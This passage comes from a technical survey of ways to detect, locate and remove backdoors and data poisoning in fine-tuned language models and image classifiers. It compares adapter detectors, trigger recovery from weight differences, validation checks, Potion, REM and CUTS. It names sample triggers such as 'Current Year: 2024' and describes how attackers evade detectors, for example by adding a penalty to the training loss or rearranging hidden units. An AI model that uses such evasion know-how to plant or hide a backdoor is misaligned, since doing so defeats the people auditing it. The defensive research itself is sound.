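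They trained a separate detector for each of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each detector then correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in a new test set. This is a strong result, although with only 50 clean adapters tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. The test attacks also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training attacks, and the attacker did not try to evade the detector.

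Lelle's results raise doubts about how well such statistics transfer between models. One measure of how unevenly an adapter's changes were spread across modules separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (area under the curve 1.00). On the 7-billion-parameter model, the area fell to 0.65, not far above guessing, because random starting values affected the measure more than the poison did. The 0.65 is a rough estimate, since that test had only four clean adapters and some of the 19 poisoned ones came from training sets with as few as three poisoned examples.

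The cut-off was sensitive to adapter rank even on the smaller model. Lelle set it using rank-16 adapters. At rank 8 it missed every poisoned adapter, and at rank 32 it flagged every clean one.

These detectors estimate whether an adapter is poisoned but don't locate the weights responsible. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examine only attention matrices, yet Li and Kim's backdoor worked without any attention updates. A backdoor can leave detectable changes in weights that it doesn't need in order to work.

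### Reading the trigger and the behaviour from the weights

Two papers from November 2026 extract more specific information from a weight difference. Khilar tries to identify the trigger by finding the token to which the altered weights respond most unusually. For token k, the score at a given layer is

score(k) = average size of ΔW × x_k

Here ΔW is the suspect model's weight matrix minus the same matrix in a trusted fine-tuned model. The vector x_k is the layer's input for that token in the base model, and the average is over the matrices that take it as input. Khilar measures how many standard deviations the score is above its average among clean models, and reports the token with the highest result in the early layers.

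Comparison with clean models is essential because all fine-tuning tends to amplify some of the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. The method therefore needs at least six clean fine-tuned models, one as the reference and five to measure normal variation. Khilar also tried to calculate the normal variation with a formula based on Fisher information, but the result correlated at only 0.058 with the measured variation. This is a reason for caution about methods such as Fine-purifying, which use curvature to predict how far ordinary training should move each weight.

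Khilar tested the method on backdoors that made a model agree with a user's wrong answer after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium, the method's top candidate out of about 50,000 tokens was part of the real trigger. But the attack still worked 97% of the time after every weight the method had examined was restored, so the weights used to find the trigger were not the ones that kept the backdoor working.

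In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) focus on the backdoor's behaviour. They build on an earlier method, Watch the Weights, which takes the strongest directions of a weight difference and flags prompts that activate them unusually strongly. They instead translate each direction into a ranked list of tokens using the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates how a change in the middle of the network affects the final output. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

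The researchers tested Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors that produced a fixed reply, introduced a topic, allowed harmful requests or criticised a particular person. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the behaviour was among the first ten tokens listed. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this result measures how useful the lists are, not how often an auditor would recognise a backdoor.

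In half the settings, training also penalised the model for behaving differently from the base model on clean prompts. This defeated methods that compare outputs or internal activity on ordinary text, but barely affected the weight comparison. An attacker could defeat the weight comparison by rearranging the hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, or by training only the matrices applied to a layer's input. No method worked against both kinds of evasion.

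Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method that searches for the trigger ranked it as highly in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. A phrase that stands out in the weight difference may therefore be one the model learned to recognise without learning any malicious behaviour.

These results help explain why researchers find traces of backdoors at different depths. Khilar looks for the trigger in the early layers that process it, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found poisoned adapters easier to distinguish in late layers. In their most heavily poisoned Llama adapters, the main direction of change in layer 21 often pointed towards the attacker's output, "HACKED".

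### Choosing an approach

The methods suit defenders with different resources:

| Method | What the defender needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher importance ratio | Triggered and clean prompts | Which weights have unusual influence on triggered prompts? |
| Activation patching | Matching prompts with and without the trigger | Which modules carry the trigger's effect? |
| Removing updates | Weights from before the poisoning, and triggered prompts for testing | Which weight changes does the backdoor need? |
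| K-FAC components | A large sample of ordinary text | Which directions in the weights does much of the text use? |
| Adapter statistics | Many adapters already labelled clean or poisoned | Is this adapter likely to be poisoned? |
| Scoring tokens by weight difference | The base model and at least six clean fine-tuned models | Which token might be part of the trigger? |
| Translating the weight difference | The base model and a J++-lens for it | What behaviour might the fine-tuning have added? |

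A defender could use these methods in sequence. If a weight comparison suggested a trigger, the defender could add it to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changed. If it did, the defender could use the prompts containing the trigger as data for patching or for computing Fisher scores. The lack of such data is the main obstacle to using either method.

An attacker who knows the method can block the first step. Khilar added the token score to the training loss as a penalty, and the method then failed on both backdoors tested. The attack still worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not drop.

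A defender who recovers the trigger may not need to locate the altered weights. On six backdoors, Khilar edited the early layers so that they stopped responding to the recovered token, which cut the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 10%. Filtering the token out of prompts cut it to 5% without changing any weights. However, copies of the model keep the edit, whereas the filter has to be run alongside each copy.

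## Checking that the flagged parameters are the right ones

Dampening can remove a backdoor even if most of the flagged parameters have nothing to do with it. A defender who only wants a working network may not mind, but the errors matter to anyone who wants to inspect the flagged weights or claim that a method locates backdoors. Five checks can test whether the right parameters were flagged. The first two work on any suspect network for which the defender can produce triggered inputs. The third and fourth need a test model that the defender has deliberately poisoned, plus clean versions of it. The fifth repeats the others.

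### How wrong a useful list can be

Here is an invented example. A network has 10 million weights, and 10,000 of them (0.1%) are truly responsible for a backdoor. A Fisher comparison flags 100,000 weights (1%), including 8,000 of the responsible ones. Precision is the share of flagged weights that are responsible, and recall is the share of responsible weights that the comparison flagged:

precision = 8,000 / 100,000 = 8%

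recall = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%

A random list of the same length would contain about 100 responsible weights, giving a precision of 0.1% and a recall of 1%. The Fisher list is 80 times better on both measures, but 92,000 of its entries are wrong. Even a perfect ranking could reach only 10% precision at this threshold, because there are only 10,000 responsible weights. Dampening the listed weights might still stop the attack, since it shrinks 80% of the responsible weights.

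Other summary figures would make these errors hard to see. The list classifies 99.06% of all weights correctly, but a method that flagged nothing would score 99.9%. The 92,000 false alarms are less than 1% of the unaltered weights, so the area under the ROC curve would be about 0.90, which sounds excellent.

### Check 1: dampen the flagged parameters

The defender dampens the flagged parameters, then measures healing and clean accuracy on images not used to compute the scores. The check passes if healing is high and clean accuracy drops little, which shows that the flagged parameters, as a group, contributed to the backdoor and that the network can work without them.

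If the attack still works after the repair, the list may have missed weights the backdoor needs, or other weights may duplicate the backdoor. If the attack stops but healing is low, the repair has replaced one wrong answer with another. If healing is high but clean accuracy falls, the list probably includes weights that the network needs for clean images.

For language models, attack success rate can fall even when the attack still works. In 2026 experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a backdoor made the models answer any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024" with a fixed refusal. The usual measure counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained that exact refusal. By this measure, switching off 32 attention heads in the Llama model cut attack success from 99.6% to 65.2%. But many of the replies counted as failed attacks were refusals in slightly different words,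 such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". With those included, the attack still worked about 99% of the time.

A second repair subtracted a pattern linked to the backdoor from the model's internal activity. Exact matching suggested that it removed 95% of the backdoor's effect in the Llama model and 75% in the Qwen model. A stricter measure uses the share of good answers:

behavioural attack success = 1 − (good answers after repair / good answers expected without the trigger)

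For the Llama model, this gives 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%, so the repair removed only about 46% of the effect. For the Qwen model, it removed 28%. The best layer for intervention also depended on the measure used. Layer 20 of the Llama model did better on exact matching, but a single reworded refusal made up 69.5% of the replies there. Intervening at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. A defender who tunes a threshold by attack success rate could choose the wrong parameters in the same way.

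### Check 2: compare with random and large weights

For each layer, the defender counts the flagged weights, picks the same number at random and applies the same shrinking factors to them. The defender matches the counts by layer because some layers affect a backdoor far more than others. The defender should also shrink an equal number of the largest weights in each layer, because shrinking a large weight changes the network more than shrinking a small one.

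The flagged list passes if changing its parameters removes more of the backdoor than changing those in any control set, at a similar clean accuracy. The scores then contain information about individual weights beyond their layer and size. With 20 random sets, a list no better than random would come first about 5% of the time. If changing the random sets works just as well, the scores may have found the right layers but not the right weights, or the backdoor may be so fragile that almost any damage to the network removes it. If changing the largest weights works as well, the defender didn't need Fisher information.

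Localisation methods can do worse than a random control. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made language models forget facts about invented authors by retraining 10% of the value vectors, which are parts of each MLP's output matrix. They chose the vectors at random or with one of three published localisation methods. On both models they tested, random choice gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining knowledge than any of the three methods. On OLMo2-7B-Instruct, random choice scored 0.582 and the best of the three methods scored 0.542.

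This control should be easier to beat with dampening than with retraining, because retraining can adjust almost any large group of weights to cancel an unwanted answer, while shrinking a random group only weakens whatever those weights were doing.

### Check 3: swap in values from a clean twin

A clean twin is a network trained from the same checkpoint, with the same settings and data order, but without the poison. The defender first copies the twin's values into only the flagged weights of the poisoned network. Then, starting again from the poisoned network, the defender copies the twin's values into only the other weights.

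| Backdoor after swapping only the flagged weights | Backdoor after swapping all the others | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Still works | The changes to the flagged weights are necessary and sufficient as a group |
| Gone | Gone | They are necessary, but the backdoor also needs changes elsewhere |
| Still works | Still works | They are sufficient, but there is a spare copy elsewhere |
| Still works | Gone | They are neither necessary nor sufficient |

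The first row is a pass. A list of every weight in the network would also pass, so the defender should repeat the swaps with random lists of the same length. Clean accuracy must also stay high after each swap. If it collapses, the two sets of weights don't work together, and losing the backdoor is only weak evidence that the list is right. Such a collapse is likely unless the twins share a late checkpoint.

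Flagged parameters that belong to ordinary edge detectors carrying the trigger's signal could pass the first two checks but fail this one. The clean twin has the same edge detectors, so copying its values would change nothing.

### Check 4: compare the list with the actual weight changes

The defender subtracts the twin's weights from the poisoned network's and measures how many of the flagged weights are among those that changed unusually. To judge what is unusual, the defender also needs the difference between at least two clean runs:

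standardised change = |poisoned weight − twin's weight| / typical difference between clean runs in that layer

Even then, some unaltered weights will stand out. If the noise follows a bell curve, a cut-off of 3 would mark about 27,000 of 10 million weights by chance, nearly three times the number of responsible weights in the invented example. Two unrelated lists of 100,000 weights from this network would also share about 1,000 by chance.

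The clean runs should follow the same training recipe as the poisoned one. When Khilar trained two clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, a detector based on weight differences wrongly flagged both. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models removed the false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test.

Overlap well above chance shows that the method is more likely to flag weights that the poisoning altered. Low overlap suggests that the method has not found the altered parameters, though the repair may still work.

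Researchers can know more reliably which weights store a piece of information if they decide in advance which weights may store it. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) did this by further training language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. Training on each group's details could change only a preselected 5% of the eligible weights. The paper then examined which weights various unlearning methods changed. In the smaller model, the ordinary method that was best at forgetting email addresses had an area under the curve of only 0.515 for finding the right weights, barely better than guessing. A method that was given the correct locations scored 0.915.

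Researchers could use the same design to plant a backdoor in known weights and directly measure the precision and recall of the importance ratio. The test would be artificial because ordinary poisoning can alter any weight.

Boglioni and colleagues also warn against judging one localisation method by its match with another, because this measures only whether the two agree. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* reports a comparison of this kind. It treats the neurons whose activity changes most when the trigger appears as the correct ones, and its defence consistently finds a large share of them on three image datasets. But the defence works by reconstructing those same changes, so the measure favours it.

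### When the weights look normal

Comparing the overall distributions of weights is a much weaker test than comparing individual weights. In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of CodeBERT, a language model for code, to detect defects, one on clean data and the other on data in which renamed variables acted as triggers. The backdoor worked 99.22% of the time, yet the attention weights and biases of the two models showed no significant differences.

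For each layer, the researchers grouped samples into 50 clusters by their activations. In the poisoned model's six lower layers, the poisoned samples were spread across all the clusters, but in the six upper layers many of them fell into a single cluster. The clean model showed no such pattern. The poisoned model's internal summaries of the triggered programs also formed about five groups, matching the five kinds of trigger.

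The backdoor may have changed the weights despite these results. A histogram shows how common each value is, not where it occurs, so shuffling all the weights in a matrix wouldn't change the histogram. A change to 0.1% of the weights would also be nearly invisible. And the study compared attention weights, whereas the language-model backdoor that Li and Kim examined depended on the MLPs.

Hussain and colleagues also tried a test similar to the twin swap, resetting attention weights that had grown relative to their values before fine-tuning. The most aggressive reset lowered attack success from 99.22% to 82.78% and accuracy from 62.30% to 60.07%. Because both figures fell, they concluded that the test gave no sign of where the backdoor was. Resetting an equal number of random attention weights would have shown whether the 16-point drop in attack success was more than the effect of general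 damage to the model.

### Check 5: repeat across seeds and data samples

The defender should first keep the network fixed and recompute the list of flagged parameters using different halves of the discovered poison and different comparison samples. The lists should overlap far more than chance would predict. If they don't, a parameter's presence on a list is weak evidence that the backdoor altered it, even if every list produces a good repair.

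The defender should then train new test networks from different random seeds and repeat the earlier checks on each. The result of each check should stay stable across networks, and perhaps the share of flagged weights in each layer should too. The lists of flagged weights can't be meaningfully compared weight by weight, because the same hidden unit can do different jobs in different networks. Consistent results suggest that the method works on this kind of backdoor. If the results vary widely, a single success was probably partly luck.

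The list of flagged parameters can be wrong even if it stays much the same when computed from different halves of the sample. If a filter finds only poisoned images of frogs, the defender will flag weights used for frogs whichever half they use, unless they compare each image with its trigger-free original.

### Two other signals for image classifiers

A defender can also compare the flagged weights with signals that don't use Fisher information, such as a neuron's pre-activation, which is its value before the network applies the nonlinear function that produces its output. Zheng, Tang and colleagues found in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* that an ordinary neuron's pre-activations roughly follow a single bell curve, with or without the trigger. In a backdoor neuron, the pre-activations for clean and triggered images form two separate humps.

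A backdoor neuron can be defined as one whose removal substantially lowers the loss on triggered images with their true labels. There are at least two ways to look for such neurons. With the poisoned training set, one can rescale each neuron's pre-activations to the same spread and prune neurons with unusually low entropy, a sign that the values don't form a single bell curve. With only clean images, one can compare each neuron's mean and variance on those images with the values the network recorded during training, and prune the neurons whose statistics differ most from the recorded ones.

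Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, both versions cut attack success from at least 93% to below 9%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, both versions cut attack success below 2% for six of the seven attacks. The seventh attack, which used reflections as triggers, still succeeded 17% of the time after the first version and 24% after the second.

These tests poisoned 10% of the training data, which makes the backdoor easier to detect with the second version. The poison shifts a neuron's recorded mean by the poisoned share times the gap between the humps. With 1% poison, as in the running example, the shift would be only a tenth as large. If the signal is present, the defender can check whether the flagged weights cluster around the same neurons. Because the two methods measure different things, agreement would be useful evidence that the flagged weights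 are the right ones.

The other signal comes from the final layer, where each class has its own weights and bias. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* describes a detector that scores each class using up to 62 statistics of these parameters, then compares the scores with those of clean models. It caught 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones. In a larger test, the false alarm rate rose to 4.19%. The detection rate also varied between networks, falling to 66% for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

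This detector identifies a suspicious model and its likely target class, not individual weights. It can support a Fisher list if the flagged final-layer weights mostly belong to that class, but a negative result is only weak evidence against the list. When attackers froze a clean final layer and trained the backdoor into the rest of the network, detection fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. A frozen final-layer weight can still carry the trigger's signal and have a high importance ratio, so the two methods could disagree even if both are correct.

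### Does locating a behaviour show where to edit it?

Research on language models suggests that knowing where a model stores something often doesn't help much in choosing where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For each fact, they scrambled the subject of a sentence stating it, restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. They then edited the facts at different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%.

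Edits worked well in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for the location results to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found almost no relationship between location results and editing success when they used other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble the location test, the two were related, although the choice of layer still mattered far more.

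Lee and colleagues ruled out poor localisation as an explanation by training facts into a known 10% of the value vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by retraining either those vectors or a different random 10%. Retraining the correct vectors gave no significant advantage across four unlearning methods, two models and five seeds.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. Their score almost perfectly identified where they had inserted facts (area under the curve 0.981), but the location matched the better of two places to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Always choosing a LoRA correction would have been right for 35 of the 36. The best place also depended on the unlearning method. Two methods selected groups of weights that overlapped by only about a quarter.

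Boglioni and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, suggest that accurate localisation may matter most for making a removal last. The method given the location of the correct weights removed the email addresses well, and further training brought back fewer of them than with the other methods. However, the methods also differed in how they trained the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of location as cleanly as Lee and colleagues' does. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation can make unlearning more robust if it identifies the mechanism behind a behaviour. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that the benefit depends on the task, and that knowledge held mainly in MLPs may be a better target than skills that rely on attention.

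These studies mostly concern facts and retraining, so they don't directly show how well dampening works on a backdoor. But they undermine the common inferences that a successful repair proves the location was right and that the right location must be the best place for a repair.

### What the Fisher studies checked

Tests of Fisher-based dampening have concentrated on check 1. Goel et al. and Schoepf et al. measured accuracy on both triggered and clean images. They also tested a range of scenarios, which covers part of check 5, although a method can heal models consistently without flagging the same weights each time.

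The main comparisons in these papers are with retraining, other unlearning methods and other importance measures. They show which repair works best, but they do not cover matched random weights (check 2), swaps with a clean twin (check 3) or overlap with known weight changes (check 4), so those checks have not been done. Raftari and colleagues come closest to check 3 with activation patching, which swaps a module's output instead of its weights. Karim and colleagues' purification method does not list backdoor weights, so only the repair can be tested.

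The missing checks would also help explain why dampening reduces accuracy. Schoepf and colleagues attribute most of the loss to wrongly selected parameters, which researchers could count directly if they planted a backdoor in known weights.

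## Whether the signal carries over to other attacks, datasets and architectures

Most of the evidence for dampening comes from one white patch on small CIFAR images. These results could carry over to a new attack in three ways. The procedure might work again, perhaps after fresh tuning. It might work with the old settings, which matters more in practice because a defender has little reliable data for tuning. Or the scores might flag the same parameters, which would suggest that backdoors tend to form in particular parts of the network.

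Researchers have tried the procedure on several new attacks, and one group did so without changing the procedure's settings. None of them compared the parameters flagged for different attacks. A fair comparison would need two backdoors in the same network, since the weights of separately trained networks don't correspond to each other.

### New triggers on a vision transformer

The best test of whether settings carry over comes from *Potion*, the dampening method with an automatic threshold search. Schoepf and colleagues kept the search settings they had used on CIFAR, including the 20% stopping level, and changed almost everything else. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, already trained on ImageNet, on poisoned images from either ImageNet or Imagenette, an easier set of ten ImageNet classes. The search calculates a new threshold α for each network, so they did not reuse the old one.

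The experiments used three triggers: a white patch in a fixed corner, the same patch in a random corner, and a faint sine wave over the whole image. They kept the benchmark's three amounts of poison and ten discovery rates, which give 30 scenarios. The table shows averages over these scenarios, with the change in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Trigger and dataset | Healed before repair | Healed, unsquared norm | Healed, Fisher | Healed, retraining |
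|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, Imagenette | 12.64% | 97.28% (−0.51) | 85.99% (−4.72) | 25.82% |
| Random corner, Imagenette | 56.33% | 97.67% (−1.55) | 74.67% (−12.38) | 65.43% |
| Sine wave, Imagenette | 14.25% | 80.78% (−2.13) | 28.75% (−0.23) | 26.15% |
| Fixed patch, ImageNet | 11.02% | 70.83% (−0.36) | 68.13% (−2.19) | 39.80% |
| Random corner, ImageNet | 53.81% | 96.87% (−0.47) | 69.74% (−4.59) | 70.60% |
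| Sine wave, ImageNet | 43.93% | 68.00% (−0.71) | 75.74% (−6.20) | 65.11% |

With the unsquared output norm, the old settings worked well on three of the six combinations. The random-corner results look slightly better than they are, because the networks classified more than half of those triggered images correctly before the repair. Even so, the repair closed about 95% of the remaining gap on Imagenette and 93% on ImageNet.

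The sine wave was harder to remove. On ImageNet, dampening with the unsquared norm healed only three percentage points more than retraining. The starting figure of 43.93% also varied widely (±36.01), so the attack had probably never worked properly in some of those networks. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a patch is easier to unlearn, even when it moves, because it is separate from the rest of the image, whereas a wave is mixed into all of it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the Imagenette results.

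They also suggest that healing is harder on ImageNet because a network must find the right class among 1,000. That can't be the whole reason, since the network healed almost completely from the random-corner patch on the same dataset. The stopping level may partly explain the poor result with the fixed patch. On CIFAR-10, about half of the permitted 20% are real aeroplanes. With 1,000 classes, hardly any poisoned images truly belong to the target class, so a search that stops just below 20% can leave the backdoor working on nearly a fifth of the discovered images. Ordinary accuracy had fallen by only 0.36 points, so the search could probably have gone further.

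The Fisher version carried over much less well, and it failed in opposite ways on two attacks. On the Imagenette sine wave, it hardly changed the network and healed little of the damage. On the random-corner patch, it lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 12 points and still left a quarter of the damage unhealed. It had a higher healing score only on ImageNet sine waves, where it lost almost nine times as much accuracy. Schoepf and colleagues did not retune it for the new attacks, so these results are stronger evidence against its old settings than against Fisher scores in general.

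With a single known poisoned image, the unsquared norm healed 72.23% of the fixed-patch damage on Imagenette but only 23.61% of the sine-wave damage. The squared norm did better on both, at 81.25% and 30.35%, whereas the unsquared norm did better on CIFAR. No method made progress on the random-corner patch from one image. A single image shows the patch in only one corner, and the repair has to work for all four.

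### Corruption without a shared pattern

Schoepf and colleagues deliberately left out one simple kind of poisoning, in which an attacker changes labels but not images. Such images have no common feature for a repair to remove. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, in their work on Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), treat this as a matter of degree. They call corruption regular if the corrupted examples resemble one another, and compare three levels:

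- Random mislabelling has low regularity, because neither the images nor the wrong labels have anything in common.
- Swapping labels between two classes has medium regularity.
- A trigger has high regularity, because every poisoned image has the same pattern and the same label.

They propose measuring regularity with a consistency score, which is a network's expected accuracy on an example left out of its training data. A network trained on other patched images will usually give a new one the attacker's label, so patched images score high. Examples with random wrong labels score low because the network cannot predict those labels.

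Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues attribute *Potion*'s failures on the two less regular kinds of corruption to where the network stores what it has learned. They think a few neurons may encode a trigger, which suits dampening, but that when mislabelled images have nothing in common, the network is unlikely to store them in the same places.

They measured accuracy, not the number or position of the parameters involved, so the explanation is inferred from the repairs that failed. The closest measurement is Goel and colleagues' plot of importance ratios for the patch and for label swaps, which is only weak evidence of a difference in concentration.

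Alternatively, a network might store each mislabelled image in only a few parameters, but different ones for each image. Finding the parameters that matter for 100 discovered images would then do little to locate those that matter for the 900 undiscovered ones. This would explain poor healing at low discovery rates, but not the failures when all the corruption is known. Counting how many parameters the search dampened for each kind of corruption would help distinguish the two explanations.

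Regularity also only roughly predicts how concentrated the parameter changes are. A trigger is highly regular, but the language-model backdoors that Li and Kim studied depended on changes in many blocks.

### Redirecting the corruption

REM adds a new part to the network to store the corruption, then deletes that part, so it doesn't require locating the corruption first. The idea comes from example-tied dropout, a training method that gives each image its own path through a reserved part of the network and removes that part after training. This works on random mislabelling, which the network memorises image by image, but fails on triggers because the network learns them as a general rule and stores them in the part that remains.

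REM adapts the method to a network that has already finished training:

1. Add new channels with random starting weights.
2. Train the original part to move away from its answers on the discovered corruption, until it gives the corrupted label less than 20% of the time. This step does not use the rest of the training set, so undiscovered corruption can't interfere.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data to restore its accuracy. Every image passes through the whole original part and a random fifth of the new part. All the discovered corrupted images share the same fifth, which turns it into a channel for the corruption. Keep pushing the original part away from the corrupted answers during this step.
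4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then delete the new channels.

In a test with the patch and half of the poison discovered, the original part gave the corrupted label 99.0% of the time at the start and about 10% after five rounds, by which point the corrupted answers had moved to the added channels.

The next table averages results over all three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates. Healing means accuracy on the corrupted training images, measured against their true labels. The combined score multiplies healing by clean accuracy, so a method that ruins clean accuracy can't score well. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

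| Method | Healed, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Combined score, CIFAR-10 | Combined score, SVHN (vision transformer) | Combined score, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 73.40 | 73.27 | 60.98 |
| Gradient ascent on the discovered corruption | 63.98% | 86.97% | 55.50 | 67.14 | 38.05 |
| Retraining | 53.61% | 90.46% | 48.52 | 56.36 | 51.49 |
| *Potion* | 49.39% | 53.06% | 36.16 | Out of memory | 42.61 |
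| No repair | 35.33% | 89.94% | 31.72 | 51.02 | 24.69 |

REM is the safer choice for a defender who doesn't know what kind of corruption the data contains. It is also nearly as fast as *Potion*, taking 10.7% of the original training time compared with 9.1%. The redirection accounts for only part of REM's advantage over *Potion*. When Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data, the CIFAR-10 score fell from 73.40 to 69.82, still far above *Potion*'s.

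*Potion* does not always fail as it does in the table. In a repeat of the CIFAR-10 tests with smaller paths through the reserved part, it kept 85.84% clean accuracy and scored 67.68, second only to REM at 76.38. The damage it does on irregular corruption may therefore depend heavily on training details.

REM is of little help to a defender who wants to find the backdoor, because it moves the corruption and discards it without identifying which of the original weights were responsible.

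### Poisoned website-traffic classifiers

Yuan and colleagues apply Fisher scores to website fingerprinting rather than image classification. Their inputs are sequences recording the number and direction of data units sent over Tor, and the trigger is a small change to the sequence. The study tests whether the procedure works on this new kind of data, using its own settings and its own method of finding poisoned samples.

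Yuan and colleagues used 300 poisoned test samples to find the poisoned training samples. They altered the test samples by inserting, splitting, merging or reversing units, and estimated each training sample's influence on the classifier's errors before and after this alteration. They classed a training sample as poisoned if its influence changed greatly.

In the first test, users visited only sites that the classifier had been trained to recognise. The second test included unknown sites. Each training set contained 3,000 poisoned samples.

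| Classifier | Accuracy on poisoned training samples | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on mixed test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sites, best undefended | 8.02% | 96.56% | 44.72% |
| Known sites, repaired | 87.03% | 96.26% | 83.24% |
| Unknown sites included, best undefended | 4.84% | 96.06% | 39.22% |
| Unknown sites included, repaired | 83.80% | 94.82% | 79.48% |

"Best" here means the undefended classifier that did best on the mixed test data. The repair clearly helps, but the comparison includes no other backdoor defence. The results also reflect both finding the poison and dampening, so they are hard to compare with the CIFAR results without the discovery rate.

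Two further tests give better evidence about the scores. When Yuan and colleagues dampened almost all the parameters instead of a selected group, accuracy on the poisoned samples fell from 86.83% to 72.36% with known sites, and from 83.88% to 26.24% with unknown ones. Selection therefore mattered, especially in the harder test with unknown sites. A random group of the same size as the selected one would have been a stricter control, since dampening nearly all the parameters is bound to do more damage than dampening a smaller group.

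In the other test, they zeroed the selected parameters instead of shrinking them. With unknown sites, accuracy on the poisoned samples fell to 67.12%. Many of the selected parameters probably had only moderate ratios and were still useful, because zeroing and shrinking would have had almost the same effect if all the ratios had been very high.

### Subtracting a corruption direction

A defender who no longer has the training data may still know what the trigger looks like. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a repair for this situation called Corrective Unlearning in Task Space (CUTS). The defender adds the trigger and the attacker's label to a small set of new images and briefly fine-tunes the backdoored network on them, which strengthens the backdoor. The change in the weights gives a direction, and the defender moves the original network the opposite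 way:

repaired weights = backdoored weights − α × (fine-tuned weights − backdoored weights)

Here α is the step size, not the dampening threshold. The defender chooses the smallest step that cuts attack success on the new images to 1% or less.

Mozafari and colleagues compared CUTS with *Potion*, giving both methods the newly triggered images instead of poisoned training samples. CLIP and DINOv3 are large pre-trained image models. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after repair for different shares of poisoned training data.

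| Network | *Potion*, 2% | *Potion*, 10% | *Potion*, 20% | CUTS, 2% | CUTS, 10% | CUTS, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.4% | 10.5% | 10.4% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 97.6% |
| Vision transformer | 95.3% | 18.2% | 12.3% | 90.8% | 77.7% | 88.2% |
| DINOv3 | 98.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 85.9% | 84.8% | 77.5% | 69.2% | 62.2% | 73.1% |

Attack success was at most 2.3% in all but one of these cases. The exception was the vision transformer with 20% poison, where the attack still worked 83.3% of the time after *Potion* had repaired the model.

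At 2% poison, *Potion* preserved more accuracy than CUTS on all four networks. At higher poison rates, *Potion* reduced the pre-trained networks to little better than guessing. On ResNet-18, however, it did better than CUTS at every poison rate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CUTS has the higher overall average for that network only because *Potion* failed on handwritten digits at the two higher rates.

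The large share of poison in the comparison set may not explain the collapses. When 20% of the set is poisoned, importance ratios are limited to about 5, so a selected weight keeps at least a fifth of its value, and the search may have to change far too many weights to stop the attack. But in Schoepf and colleagues' own tests, 1,000 poisoned images made up roughly a tenth of Imagenette, and *Potion* still repaired a similar vision transformer with little damage.

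Changes to the method are a more likely cause. Mozafari and colleagues ran the search until attack success fell below 1%, whereas the original stops at 20% of the starting level. They also describe *Potion* as using only poisoned samples, although the published method needs a second set of scores from the training data. It isn't clear what they used instead. Their results are therefore good evidence that CUTS works without training data, but weaker evidence about how dampening performs when a defender has the data it needs.

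Mozafari and colleagues also ran a control that the dampening studies lack. They subtracted a random direction of the same size in each layer. On CLIP the attack still worked every time, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. On ResNet-18 random directions badly damaged the network, so the control is less informative there.

CUTS can also help with mislabelling. On CLIP, it closed an average of 69.4% of the accuracy gap between networks trained on wrong labels and networks trained on clean data. For networks trained from scratch, the average was only 27.46%. Like REM, CUTS repairs a network without identifying the weights responsible, since the direction it subtracts can involve nearly every weight.

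### Choosing weights from stored gradients

RELOAD does select individual weights, using a ratio that looks similar to the importance ratio but works differently. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for organisations that must delete personal data before they have time to unlearn it. The organisation keeps the total gradient from the end of training. It can then subtract the gradient on the remaining data from this total to get the gradient on the deleted data, without needing the deleted data.

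RELOAD first takes one step that raises the loss on the deleted data. It then calculates a "knowledge value" for each weight:

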